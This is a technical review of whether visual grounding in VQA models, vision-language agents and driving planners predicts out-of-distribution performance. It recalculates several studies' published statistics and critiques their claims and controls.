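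The VQA-CP benchmark was part of the problem. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, pointed out that answers common in its training set are rare in its test set and vice versa, and that most methods exploited this, by design or by accident. Many researchers also tuned their methods on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. On some question types, guessing at random, with answers that were rarer in training made more likely, beat the best published methods.

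VisFIS, a later method by Ying and colleagues, did pass the random-region control. It trains a model to match the human rankings, to answer from the important regions alone, to be unsure when it has only unimportant regions, and to give unimportant regions no weight. It beat earlier methods by up to 4.7 points on OOD data, and random regions did not produce the improvement. But measuring whether models were right for the right reasons on familiar data predicted OOD accuracy no better than familiar accuracy alone.

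### Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding

Progress also depended on a better measure of grounding. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, proposed one that removes objects from the model's input, a form of intervention test. The model answers each question three times: with all the objects detected in the picture, with only the relevant ones and with only irrelevant ones. For question j,

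FPVGⱼ = 1 if a_all = a_rel and a_all ≠ a_irrel, and 0 otherwise.

The model's score, FPVG₊, is its average over all questions. The measure is meant to be plausible because people would agree that the relevant objects matter, and faithful because it tests whether the answer depends on them.

Take an invented picture of a red kettle on a white table, and the question "What colour is the kettle?" Four models might respond like this:

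| All objects | Only the kettle | Only other objects | Grounded | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | White | Yes | Yes |
| Blue | Blue | White | Yes | No |
| Red | Red | Red | No | Yes |
| Red | Black | White | No | Yes |

The second model gets the colour wrong, but its answer depends on the kettle. The third answers "red" even with no kettle in view, so it may give that answer by default. The fourth needs other objects to get the right answer.

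On GQA, the main models' FPVG₊ scores ranged from 23% to 36% and did not follow accuracy. The pretrained model OSCAR+ had the highest accuracy (70.5%) but an FPVG₊ of only 26.4%. The best-grounded model, VLR, answered 57.3% of questions correctly. VLR comes from the research group that developed FPVG, and it applies fixed rules to a list of detected objects, so it has little opportunity to learn which answers are common.

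The measure depends on complete annotations. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a football player's shirt, where the dataset lists only one of several players. When that player is removed, the teammates' shirts still show the colour, so the model can give the same answer and fail the test even though its answer was well grounded.

### Within one model and across several

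Reich and colleagues trained six models on GQA-101k and compared well-grounded with badly grounded questions in both tests. They published the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, r, which converts to an accuracy of r / (1 + r). The last two columns show that accuracy in-distribution and then OOD, and all figures are in percent:

| Model | FPVG₊, OOD | Accuracy, OOD | Well-grounded questions | Badly grounded questions |
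|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 19.3 | 30.8 | 57 → 44 | 53 → 30 |
| UpDn with HINT | 19.6 | 31.3 | 58 → 46 | 53 → 30 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 25.2 | 33.4 | 58 → 46 | 55 → 32 |
| MAC | 16.7 | 31.3 | 59 → 44 | 54 → 31 |
| MMN | 17.9 | 36.5 | 66 → 55 | 53 → 36 |
| VLR | 38.5 | 56.4 | 66 → 68 | 52 → 51 |

Every model lost less accuracy on the well-grounded questions than on the rest. UpDn lost about 14 points on the well-grounded questions and 23 on the others. But models with higher grounding scores did not reliably have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. MMN, which turns each question into a small program, had a lower grounding score than UpDn with VisFIS but higher OOD accuracy. The correlation between grounding score and OOD accuracy is 0.92 across all six models, but 0.07 when VLR is excluded.

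Both patterns can hold because a model's accuracy is a weighted average,

accuracy = g × p₊ + (1 − g) × p₋,

where g is the share of well-grounded questions, p₊ the accuracy on them and p₋ the accuracy on the others. In the OOD test, p₊ is higher than p₋ for every model, which is the pattern within models. But p₊ and p₋ also differ between models, and g is small for all of them except VLR. MMN beats VisFIS because it is more often right on both kinds of question. If MMN's g rose from 18% to VisFIS's 25% and nothing else changed, its OOD accuracy would rise by little more than 1 point. (Accuracies calculated this way come out 1 to 3 points above the published ones, for reasons that are unclear.)

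The pattern within models is also partly to be expected. A question counts as badly grounded if the model's answer stays the same when the relevant objects are removed, and that answer will often be the one its training made most likely. In GQA-101k, such answers are wrong more often. The result therefore confirms that models do worse when they rely on learned answers that no longer fit, but it is little evidence about other kinds of unfamiliar data.

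It also depends on the test with irrelevant objects. When Reich and colleagues dropped that condition, the trend reversed, and UpDn's accuracy fell from 62% to 37% on "well-grounded" questions and from 26% to 18% on the others. They took this as a sign that the shorter test was faulty, partly because the result contradicted what they expected of OOD tests. That argument is somewhat circular. Their better argument is that a model that ignores the picture would pass the shorter test on every question.

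### Passing the test without the image

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, offered an explanation for why the link had been so hard to pin down. In an ideal test, they argue, a correct answer requires both grounding and sound reasoning:

correct answer → grounding and reasoning.

On this view, a correct answer requires good grounding, but good grounding doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model can use the right object and still draw the wrong conclusion. In four existing out-of-distribution tests, including VQA-CP, however, between 64% and 78% of the correct answers were badly grounded. If a model can pass most of a test without grounding, its score and the quality of its grounding can change independently.

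Yes/no questions probably inflate these shares. A model may use the kettle to correctly answer "yes" to "Is the kettle red?", then answer "yes" again without the kettle because it has to give some answer. FPVG counts that as bad grounding. Among open questions, where a model is less likely to repeat its answer by chance, 51% to 68% of correct answers were still badly grounded.

The pattern within models is weaker, however, when open questions are considered separately. On a larger relative of GQA-101k, UpDn lost 13 points of accuracy on well-grounded questions and 22 on badly grounded ones. On open questions alone, it lost 18 and 19 points respectively. It still retained a smaller fraction of its accuracy on the badly grounded open questions (0.58 against 0.76), so the conclusion depends on whether one compares points or fractions.

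Reich and Schultz then built a test that is harder to pass by guessing. They took about 16,000 GQA questions whose answer is the name of an object and swapped that object for others of the same kind. This changed the correct answer, for example from "cat" to "dog" or "bird", but kept the wording of the question. Their models received each object as a written name with attributes and a position, so the researchers could edit those entries instead of redrawing the pictures. This produced about 156,000 altered questions.

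They also changed how the models were trained. Their earlier paper, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), had shown that the information a question depends on was often missing from the models' visual input, because the object detector had made mistakes. A model can hardly learn to rely on a cat that its input calls a pillow. A procedure called Infusion corrects such entries in the training data and leaves the questions and answers alone. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

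| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Original, with Infusion | Altered, with Infusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1 | 16.3 | 41.7 | 64.4 |
| LXMERT | 42.0 | 13.8 | 42.2 | 58.7 |
| MMN | 43.1 | 21.1 | 43.8 | 59.9 |
| MAC | 40.4 | 15.8 | 40.8 | 63.9 |
| VLR (rules, so no Infusion) | 39.1 | 81.2 | – | – |

In this test, Infusion improved both accuracy and grounding on the altered questions. With ordinary training, accuracy was very low, and 20% to 38% of the few correct answers were badly grounded. With Infusion, accuracy roughly tripled or quadrupled, and only 4% to 7% of the correct answers were badly grounded. UpDn's grounding score rose from 27% to 66%.

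But Infusion raised scores on the original questions by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. For the altered questions, the researchers wrote the correct names into the input, as Infusion does during training, while the input for the original questions still contains the detector's mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to rely on the relevant objects when their input describes those objects correctly, but not that they would do so with the flawed vision of an ordinary system.

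### What carries over to agents

The random-region control also applies directly to agents. If developers reward an agent for grounded steps and it then does better on unfamiliar websites, they should repeat the training with rewards based on the wrong screenshots. If the gain remains, grounding did not cause it. They should also test the original agent on familiar sites, because HINT improved results on VQA-CP but worsened them on ordinary questions.

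A test on unfamiliar tasks should also require the agent to use the image. If a website has new colours but keeps its Continue button in the usual corner, an agent could succeed by habit, much as models could on the older OOD tests. VLR's effect on the correlation shows that one unusual model can produce most of the trend when only a few models are compared, so such comparisons need caution, including the one of eight models by Rahman and colleagues.

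FPVG itself is harder to transfer to agents because it needs a list of the relevant objects for every question, and the relevant elements on a screen change at every step. Removing everything but one button from a page would also cause the same problems with memory and odd-looking images as other edits to an agent's screen.

VQA-CP and agent tasks differ most in what is unfamiliar. VQA-CP changed how often each answer was correct but deliberately kept the pictures familiar, so relying on the picture was always the safer choice. A new website or house changes what the agent sees. If the agent recognizes objects less reliably there, relying on the image is also risky, and the agent may do better by following a habit that still fits the task than by acting on an image it has misread.

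## Does step grounding predict anything that ordinary accuracy does not?

Rahman and colleagues report that models with a higher step grounding rate (SGR) keep more of their performance on unfamiliar tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. They tested eight models, from the small CLIP-ViL to GPT-4o, on video questions (STAR), indoor navigation (R2R) and household tasks (TEACh). Each benchmark had an out-of-distribution (OOD) version with new combinations of actions and objects, new houses or new recipes. But strong models tend to do well at everything. If the models with a higher SGR also scored higher on familiar tasks, those scores might have predicted the OOD results just as well, without parsing any traces.

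### What accuracy already predicts

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for more than 3,000 trained image models. On a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line for many pairs of test sets. The fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size or the amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it. Checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) also stayed on the line.

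Their theory for this is a toy case with two classes, each a cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For a classifier that knows nothing about the shift, and in many dimensions,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy falls to 75.8%, and one with 97.7% falls to 91.9%. The better model loses 5.8 points and the weaker one 8.3, although the shift affects both in the same way. A smaller drop can therefore simply mean that a model was better to begin with.

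Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a measure that allows for this. They fit a curve β to ordinary models, which gives the OOD accuracy to expect at each level of in-distribution accuracy, and define

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy).

A model on the curve scores zero. Among the 204 ImageNet models tested, most techniques meant to improve robustness did little or nothing to improve it on natural shifts. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but even the best of these models gained only about 2 points on the shifts between datasets.

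A model can have high effective robustness and still not be useful. Models trained to resist small adversarial changes to their input had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on neighbouring video frames. But compared with ordinary versions of ResNet-50, a common architecture, they were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique causes in a given model.

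Step grounding tells us more than accuracy does only if it predicts effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks lies from the level expected given its accuracy on familiar ones. Testing this requires models that differ in effective robustness.

### Where the line breaks

In-distribution accuracy does not always predict out-of-distribution accuracy. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had out-of-distribution accuracy ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Plain random noise also weakened the linear relationship between the two accuracies, with an R² of 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that had the same statistical structure as the images. On wildlife camera photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

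Later work found cases where the relationship reverses. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) shows that choosing the model with the best in-distribution (ID) score can mean missing the one that does best on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can cause this reversal. Shortcuts can also cause it when a model relies on them instead of the features that matter.

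Accuracy on familiar data can also fail to predict accuracy on out-of-distribution data when the models come from different families. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 image classifiers with 39 vision-language models. The vision-language model CLIP-RN50 was right on 57.9% of ImageNet pictures, against 73.3% for the classifier ResNet-50. On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of the same kinds of objects, CLIP-RN50 led by 56.2% to 36.1%. ImageNet accuracy predicted most out-of-distribution results well within each family, but across all 75 models it predicted almost nothing on three of the five out-of-distribution test sets.

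Shi and colleagues proposed a different predictor, which is how bad a model's mistakes are on familiar pictures. Mistaking an ostrich for a crane is a small error in a tree of categories, and mistaking it for a lion is a large one. A model that makes the second mistake may be relying on the grass in the background. The R² values for OOD accuracy across all the models were:

| OOD test set | ImageNet accuracy | Severity of mistakes |
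|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 | 0.92 |

A measure taken on familiar data can therefore predict better than accuracy does. It did so on the four sets where accuracy left much of the variation unexplained, but did much worse on the one set where accuracy left little unexplained.

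*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that predict out-of-distribution performance, found that current methods fail when groups within the data differ by a strong spurious correlation. Shortcuts are most damaging in that situation, so a good measure of grounding would be most useful there.

### Recalculating the eight-model study

Rahman and colleagues' published tables contain enough data to check whether their models depart from the line. The correlations, residuals and intervals below are recalculated from those tables, except where the text attributes a value to the paper.

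STAR shows the method. A straight line through the eight models gives

expected OOD accuracy = 1.544 × in-distribution accuracy − 47.95.

For GPT-4V, with 74.6% in-distribution, the expected OOD accuracy is 67.26%. The published figure is 67.7%, so its effective robustness is 0.44 points. A second line predicts SGR from in-distribution accuracy in the same way. What matters is whether models with more grounding than their accuracy suggests also do better on OOD data than their accuracy suggests:

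| Model | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy minus expected | SGR | SGR minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 62.3 | 48.7 | +0.43 | 48.2 | +0.98 |
| VideoChat | 67.8 | 55.9 | −0.86 | 54.6 | −1.70 |
| VideoLLaMA | 68.9 | 58.4 | −0.06 | 57.8 | −0.32 |
| Video-LLaVA | 71.4 | 62.8 | +0.48 | 62.1 | −0.14 |
| InternVL2-7B | 72.1 | 63.2 | −0.20 | 63.8 | +0.40 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 73.2 | 64.9 | −0.20 | 65.4 | +0.19 |
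| GPT-4V | 74.6 | 67.7 | +0.44 | 68.3 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 77.3 | 71.4 | −0.03 | 71.8 | −0.18 |

In-distribution accuracy alone correlates with OOD accuracy at 0.998, and no model is more than 0.9 points from the line. The correlation between the two "minus expected" columns is the partial correlation, which is what remains of the link between SGR and OOD accuracy when in-distribution accuracy is held fixed. It is 0.79. That sounds high, but it describes SGR's share of the 0.4% of the variation in OOD accuracy that in-distribution accuracy leaves unexplained. (Putting both accuracies on the probit scale lowers it to about 0.73.)

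The same calculation for all three benchmarks, using the change from in-distribution to OOD score, gives:

| Correlation | STAR | R2R | TEACh |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR with in-distribution score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SGR with change in score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| In-distribution score with change in score | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| SGR with change, in-distribution score held fixed | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.71 |
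| The same, without VideoChat | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.21 |

Before adjustment, SGR predicts the change about as well as the in-distribution score does. After adjustment, it retains some predictive value on STAR and TEACh but none on R2R. Most of that value comes from a single model, VideoChat, which has less grounding and a larger drop than its accuracy suggests. The partial correlations are each based on eight models, and their 95% intervals run from 0.08 to 0.97 on STAR, from −0.78 to 0.73 on R2R and from −0.10 to 0.95 on TEACh. These data are compatible with SGR adding a lot of information or almost none.

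SGR and accuracy hardly differ as measures of these models. The eight models rank in the same order by in-distribution score, SGR and OOD score, and that order is the same on all three benchmarks. On STAR, only about 1% of the variation in SGR is unrelated to accuracy, which is too little for any statistical adjustment to show much about what SGR predicts beyond accuracy.

Five models with about 7 billion parameters each differ by 5.4 points in accuracy on STAR, so having similar parameter counts does not make them equally capable. Rahman and colleagues argue that grounding is independent of capability because SGR varies by 10.8 points among these models. But the models rank in the same order on SGR and STAR accuracy, and the correlation between the two measures is above 0.99 within this group too.

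The distances from the line are also small compared with sampling error. A score of 46% on TEACh's 312 OOD tasks has a standard error of about 2.8 points, but no model is more than 1 point from the line on any benchmark. The models could fit the line this closely if they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but differences this small don't support much interpretation.

### Reported results that the tables don't reproduce

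The paper reports correlations between SGR and OOD retention of 0.81, 0.85 and 0.82 on the separate benchmarks, but calculating them from its tables gives 0.99 on each. Across all 24 results, the paper reports 0.83, while the tables give 0.95 for retention and 0.68 for the change in points. The paper also calls SGR and its temporal consistency score "moderately correlated" at 0.79, but the table gives more than 0.99 on STAR. The researchers may have defined retention differently or used data on individual questions, which the tables don't contain. Using individual questions would explain why the published values are mostly lower, since averages over many questions usually correlate more strongly than single answers.

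The paper's main control is harder to assess for the same reason. The paper reports a partial correlation of 0.68 with accuracy held fixed, but pooling all 24 results in its tables across benchmarks gives 0.96. The 0.96 is misleading because STAR has the highest in-distribution scores and the largest average drop, while TEACh has the lowest scores and the smallest drop. Pooling therefore lowers the correlation between accuracy and change from at least 0.92 within each benchmark to 0.13, so holding accuracy fixed removes very little. A fair control has to compare models within each benchmark.

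Another claim concerns matched pairs. According to the paper, whenever two models are within 1% of each other in accuracy, the one with the higher SGR suffers 4–7% less OOD degradation. The tables contain five such pairs:

| Benchmark | Lower SGR (drop) | Higher SGR (drop) | Smaller drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Video-LLaVA (8.6) | InternVL2-7B (8.9) | Lower SGR |
| R2R | Video-LLaVA (8.6) | InternVL2-7B (9.1) | Lower SGR |
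| TEACh | Video-LLaVA (7.2) | InternVL2-7B (7.5) | Lower SGR |
| R2R | InternVL2-7B (9.1) | LLaVA-1.6 (8.4) | Higher SGR |
| R2R | LLaVA-1.6 (8.4) | GPT-4V (6.8) | Higher SGR |

Three of the five comparisons contradict the claim. In each, InternVL2-7B has higher SGR and slightly higher accuracy than Video-LLaVA, but its performance drops more. The gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 points are too small to show that grounding hurts. In the two comparisons that agree with the claim, the advantage is 0.7 and 1.6 points, or about 8% and 19% of the other model's drop, so "4–7%" doesn't fit as either percentage points or a relative reduction.

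The published hallucination rates are all below 1 − SGR, which should be their minimum. The shortfall ranges from 12.0 to 18.7 points and averages 16.0. That is close to the 14.2% of steps that the checker could not verify, so unverifiable claims may have lowered the SGR even though, according to the paper, it excludes such steps. If so, a low SGR partly reflects how often a model mentions things the detectors can't judge.

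Six of the eight OOD scores on TEACh also cannot be simple success rates over 312 tasks. CLIP-ViL's 31.8%, for example, would require 99.2 successes, while 99 successes give 31.7% and 100 give 32.1%. Averaging over several runs or giving partial credit for unfinished tasks would explain this. These mismatches don't show that the main result is wrong, but nobody can tell how it was calculated without the underlying data.

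### Eight models are not 24 observations

The study treats its eight models, each tested on three benchmarks, as 24 data points. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r assumes that the points are independent. It is calculated by converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back. For r = 0.83, the interval is 0.64 to 0.92 with 24 points and 0.30 to 0.97 with eight. The paper reports a narrower interval, 0.76 to 0.91, which by this formula would require about 57 independent points.

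The 24 results are far from independent because they come from only eight models, which rank in much the same order on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o is first and CLIP-ViL is last on STAR, R2R and TEACh. The extra benchmarks show that the pattern isn't peculiar to one kind of task, but they provide little evidence about whether it would hold for a ninth model.

Using the change in score as the outcome is also a problem, because the change is calculated partly from the in-distribution score. On STAR, each extra point of in-distribution accuracy goes with 1.54 more points of OOD accuracy, and so with a drop that is 0.54 points smaller. Any quantity that rises with in-distribution accuracy will therefore correlate with the change, whether or not it measures grounding. Once in-distribution accuracy is held fixed, the OOD score and the change differ only by a constant, so it doesn't matter which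 one is used.

### A measure that did add something

A study of single images comes closer to answering this question. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked 40 open vision-language models whether particular objects were present in photographs. Ordinary accuracy poorly predicted how often models reported absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between the rate of these false reports and errors on random objects was −0.15.

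Their measure is an intervention test. To find out how much a model relies on the scene, they erase an object from a photograph, leave its usual companions in place and ask whether the object is there. They then subtract the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph. Suppose a model is wrong 40% of the time about the erased object and 10% of the time about the unrelated one. Its reliance is 0.30. The predicted error on a new test set is

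predicted error = ordinary error + Σ (reliance on a cue × share of questions on which that cue misleads).

If the scene is misleading for 80% of the new questions, this model's predicted error rises by 24 percentage points. A separate detector estimates the share of questions with misleading scenes, and correcting for its errors requires between 650 and 1,200 labelled examples from the new setting.

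Before the relevant models answered the test questions, the researchers recorded several predictions as cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change). One prediction used a score for how much each model relied on words, measured by pasting a misleading word onto pictures. Among nine models not used to design the score, it predicted which would be misled by handwritten stickers in real photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.90 after adjusting for each model's general tendency to answer "yes".

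Mohammad and Younis also used the formula to choose a model for each of 87 test sets. Its choice differed from that of ordinary error on 29 sets and was better on 27 of those. On new images from two collections where most questions were misleading, the chosen model's error fell from 30.4% to 18.8%. The improvement they had predicted on a third collection, COCO, did not appear. Nearly all the models answered its misleading questions correctly, so there was little to gain. With all 30 candidate models, the formula did worse than ordinary error on everyday questions, where few cues mislead.

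Reliance on the scene was also a poor predictor of reliance on pasted text (a rank correlation of −0.34, with an interval that includes zero). If models that avoid one shortcut often rely on another, a single grounding score is unlikely to predict every kind of OOD result. The study doesn't test step grounding, because its models wrote no traces and took no actions, but it does show that measuring what a model uses can predict failures that ordinary accuracy does not.

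### A test that could decide the matter

A better test of SGR would need more models, and current ones, since all eight in the study date from 2024 or earlier. By a standard approximation, about 30 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.5, and about 86 would give the same chance for one of 0.3. The models must be independent for these estimates to hold, so five versions of the same model would not count as five. The test would also need pairs of models with similar accuracy and clearly different SGR. On STAR, no model's SGR differs from its expected value by more than 1.7 points, while changing the verifier settings can move a score by up to 8%.

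Researchers could find such pairs with fewer resources by comparing checkpoints. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) evaluates successive checkpoints of a model on several OOD sets, uses regression to remove what in-distribution performance predicts, and correlates what is left. The same procedure would work with SGR in place of one of the OOD sets. Ordinary training may not produce enough variation, because the checkpoints of Miller and colleagues stayed on the line relating in-distribution to OOD accuracy. Researchers could add training runs that reward grounded steps and, as the work on visual question answering suggests, control runs that reward agreement with the wrong images.

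The choice of OOD tasks matters as much as the choice of models. One set should make an agent's habit fail, for example by moving the Continue button to an unexpected place. Another should change only how things look, so the habit still works but recognition is harder. If grounding protects agents from shortcuts, SGR should predict effective robustness more strongly on the first set than on the second. If it predicts robustness equally well on both, that would suggest SGR measures general ability that the in-distribution score misses.

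Before running any OOD task, the researchers should publish each model's predicted score from two formulas, one using only the in-distribution score and the other adding SGR. They should fit both formulas on one group of models and test them on another. SGR is useful if the second formula has clearly smaller errors on the test group. A third formula, with an intervention measure in place of SGR, would show whether checking claims improves the predictions beyond what editing images achieves.

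Finally, the analysis should use individual tasks as well as averages. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if model i completes OOD task j. A suitable model is

log-odds(yᵢⱼ = 1) = b × Aᵢ + c × Gᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ,

where Aᵢ is the model's in-distribution score, Gᵢ its in-distribution SGR, uᵢ whatever else makes the model strong or weak, and vⱼ how easy the task is. The coefficient c measures what grounding adds. Because uᵢ is shared by all of a model's tasks, thousands of tasks cannot pass for thousands of models. The data could also show whether a model fails more often in the particular runs where its claims are false, as the visual question answering models did on badly grounded questions. For agents, that comparison should use only the early steps of each run. An agent that has already gone wrong may start making false claims because it is lost, and its later steps would then make poor grounding look like the cause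 of a failure that came first.

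## Does training or steering for grounded reasoning help robots and vehicles in unfamiliar scenes?

Rahman and colleagues compared existing models, so they couldn't isolate the effect of grounding. Several groups working with robots and driving models have instead started from one model, changed how it reasons and measured its performance in unfamiliar scenes. These experiments still need controls, because a reward meant to improve grounding can change other things too, as the work on visual question answering showed.

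### Two links that can break

Most of these experiments don't target grounding alone. Suppose a robot has to put some soup and some butter in a basket, and both are still on the table:

| The robot's plan | What it then does | Plan fits the image | Action fits the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The basket is empty. Now pick up the soup." | Picks up the soup | Yes | Yes |
| "The basket is empty. Now pick up the soup." | Picks up the cream cheese | Yes | No |
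| "The soup is in the basket. Now pick up the butter." | Picks up the butter | No | Yes |
| "The soup is in the basket. Now pick up the butter." | Picks up the soup | No | No |

Image-plan agreement is grounding, and plan-action agreement means the robot follows its written plan. A method that improves only plan-action agreement would fix the second row but would also turn the lucky mistake in the fourth row into the failure in the third.

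### Better driving without better reasoning

Driving models often learn in two stages. They first imitate annotated demonstrations, and then reinforcement learning rewards them for planning paths close to the one a human driver took. Foutter and colleagues asked whether the second stage also improves their reasoning. They ran two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 samples of public driving data. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each trace fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

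Reinforcement learning improved the path's sideways position most reliably in samples where it also improved the reasoning trace. But the path also improved in samples where the trace didn't fit the scene before or after this training, and in samples where the trace was better before it. When the traces from before and after were of similar quality, the distance travelled along the road improved about equally whether they were grounded or not.

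Foutter and colleagues suspect that the model learns to bypass its reasoning. That is possible, but a model can also get better at acting on the same reasoning. If an earlier and a later version both write "slow down for the bend" and the later one brakes more smoothly, the path improves even though it still depends on the reasoning. The study is also small, with 200 samples divided into six groups and apparently one annotator.

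### Pinocchio: a reward for consistency

Foutter and colleagues then rewarded the reasoning directly. Their planner writes a scene description, a justification and a decision, and then outputs 24 waypoints for the next six seconds. A fallen tree across the lane shows what the five consistency checks look for:

| Check | Passes, for example, if |
|---|---|
| Scene description fits image | The description mentions the tree |
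| Justification fits image | The left lane is free, as the justification assumes |
| Decision fits justification | The decision is to change lanes to the left |
| Path fits decision | The waypoints cross into the left lane |
| Path fits justification | The car slows down first, if the justification says so |

For the second check, the judge is instructed to ignore the scene description and assess whether the justification fits the camera image, although the paper introduces this check as a comparison between the description and the justification. In practice, two checks compare the plan with the image, one assesses whether the text is internally coherent, and two compare the plan with the action.

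The critic, Pinocchio, is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates the probability of passing each check. It learned from 40,000 examples labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro. A quarter were Gemini's own annotations and a quarter were the planner's outputs. The other half contained deliberate errors, such as a scene description taken from another drive.

On 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against Gemini's labels was 0.94 for the decision check but only 0.81 and 0.78 for the two image checks, so the reward is least reliable on grounding.

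For each planned drive, the reward is

r = −(path error in metres) + Σ ln P(check passes) + format reward,

where the sum covers the five checks and the path error is the average distance from the human driver's waypoints. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.01, the sum is −5.03, so one clear failure costs as much as an extra 4.5 metres of path error. The planner trained on about 100,000 scenarios from the United States. It produced 16 responses to each, and the training reinforced those with above-average rewards.

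Foutter and colleagues compared this planner with others trained from the same starting point. One received a reward only for a small path error. Another received its reward from a general VLM judge, which compared the planner's output with a reference trace and path. On about 20,000 scenarios from Germany, the error in metres and the pass rates in percent were:

| Reward | Path error | Scene fits image | Justification fits image | Decision fits justification | Path fits decision | Path fits justification | All five |
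|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Path error | 4.17 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 43.4 |
| VLM judge | 4.28 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 57.5 |
| Path error and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 61.4 |

Pinocchio's reported faithfulness gains over the two baselines, given in the abstract as 4% and 18%, are percentage-point differences in the last column (61.4 against 57.5 and 43.4). Passing all five checks is only behavioural evidence of faithfulness.

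The source of the gain depends on which planner Pinocchio's is compared with. It beats the path-error planner on every check, especially the scene description. But it does worse than the VLM-judge planner on both image checks and leads only on the two that involve the path, so its 4-point advantage over that planner comes from plan-action agreement rather than better grounding. Gemini also graded the final results, which may favour a planner trained to score well with a critic that learned from Gemini's labels.

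The two kinds of agreement tend to fail together. The Pinocchio planner fails the scene check in 30.8% of outputs and the path-justification check in 28.9%, but fails at least one of the five checks in 38.6%. At least 21% of its outputs must therefore fail both, compared with 9% if the failures were independent. Bad descriptions might cause bad plans, but difficult scenes could also cause both kinds of failure, as could a judge that grades every check more harshly after finding one error.

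### Does the consistent planner cope better elsewhere?

German roads are a mild test of unfamiliar conditions for a planner trained in the United States. Foutter and colleagues also tested the planners on about 15,000 unseen American scenarios, where the path-error planner's average error was 3.75 metres. Its error was 0.42 metres higher in Germany, compared with increases of 0.47 metres for the Pinocchio planner and 0.48 metres for the VLM-judge planner. On the largest samples in the study, training for consistency therefore did not reduce the increase in error in an unfamiliar country.

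For a harder test, the researchers took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini paint one hazard into each camera image, such as a fire in the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. There is no correct path to compare with, so Gemini judged responsiveness. It saw the original and edited images and the planner's response to each, and awarded 0, 1 or 2 points on three questions:

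- Does the reasoning correctly identify the hazard and state a sensible reaction?
- Does the path change in a way that suits the hazard?
- Are the reasoning and the path consistent with each other and with the hazard?

Only 2 points counted as a success. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of scenes:

| Planner | Scenes | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Consistent response |
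|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path error and Pinocchio | 66 | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| VLM judge | 66 | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Path error | 66 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 65 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The paper's claim of 1.6 times the responsiveness is based on 5 scenes against 3, a gap that can easily arise by chance. The difference in path responses is larger, at 21 against 16, but is still weak evidence. Alpamayo-1.5 does even worse on that measure, but it is a different model with different training, so the comparison is poor evidence of the reward's effect.

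The results also don't suggest that better grounding on ordinary roads leads to better reactions to hazards. The VLM-judge planner had the best-grounded scene descriptions in Germany but named the fewest hazards. The Pinocchio planner changed its path suitably in 21 scenes but gave a fully correct account of the hazard in only 12, so in at least 9 scenes it changed its path suitably without a fully correct account.

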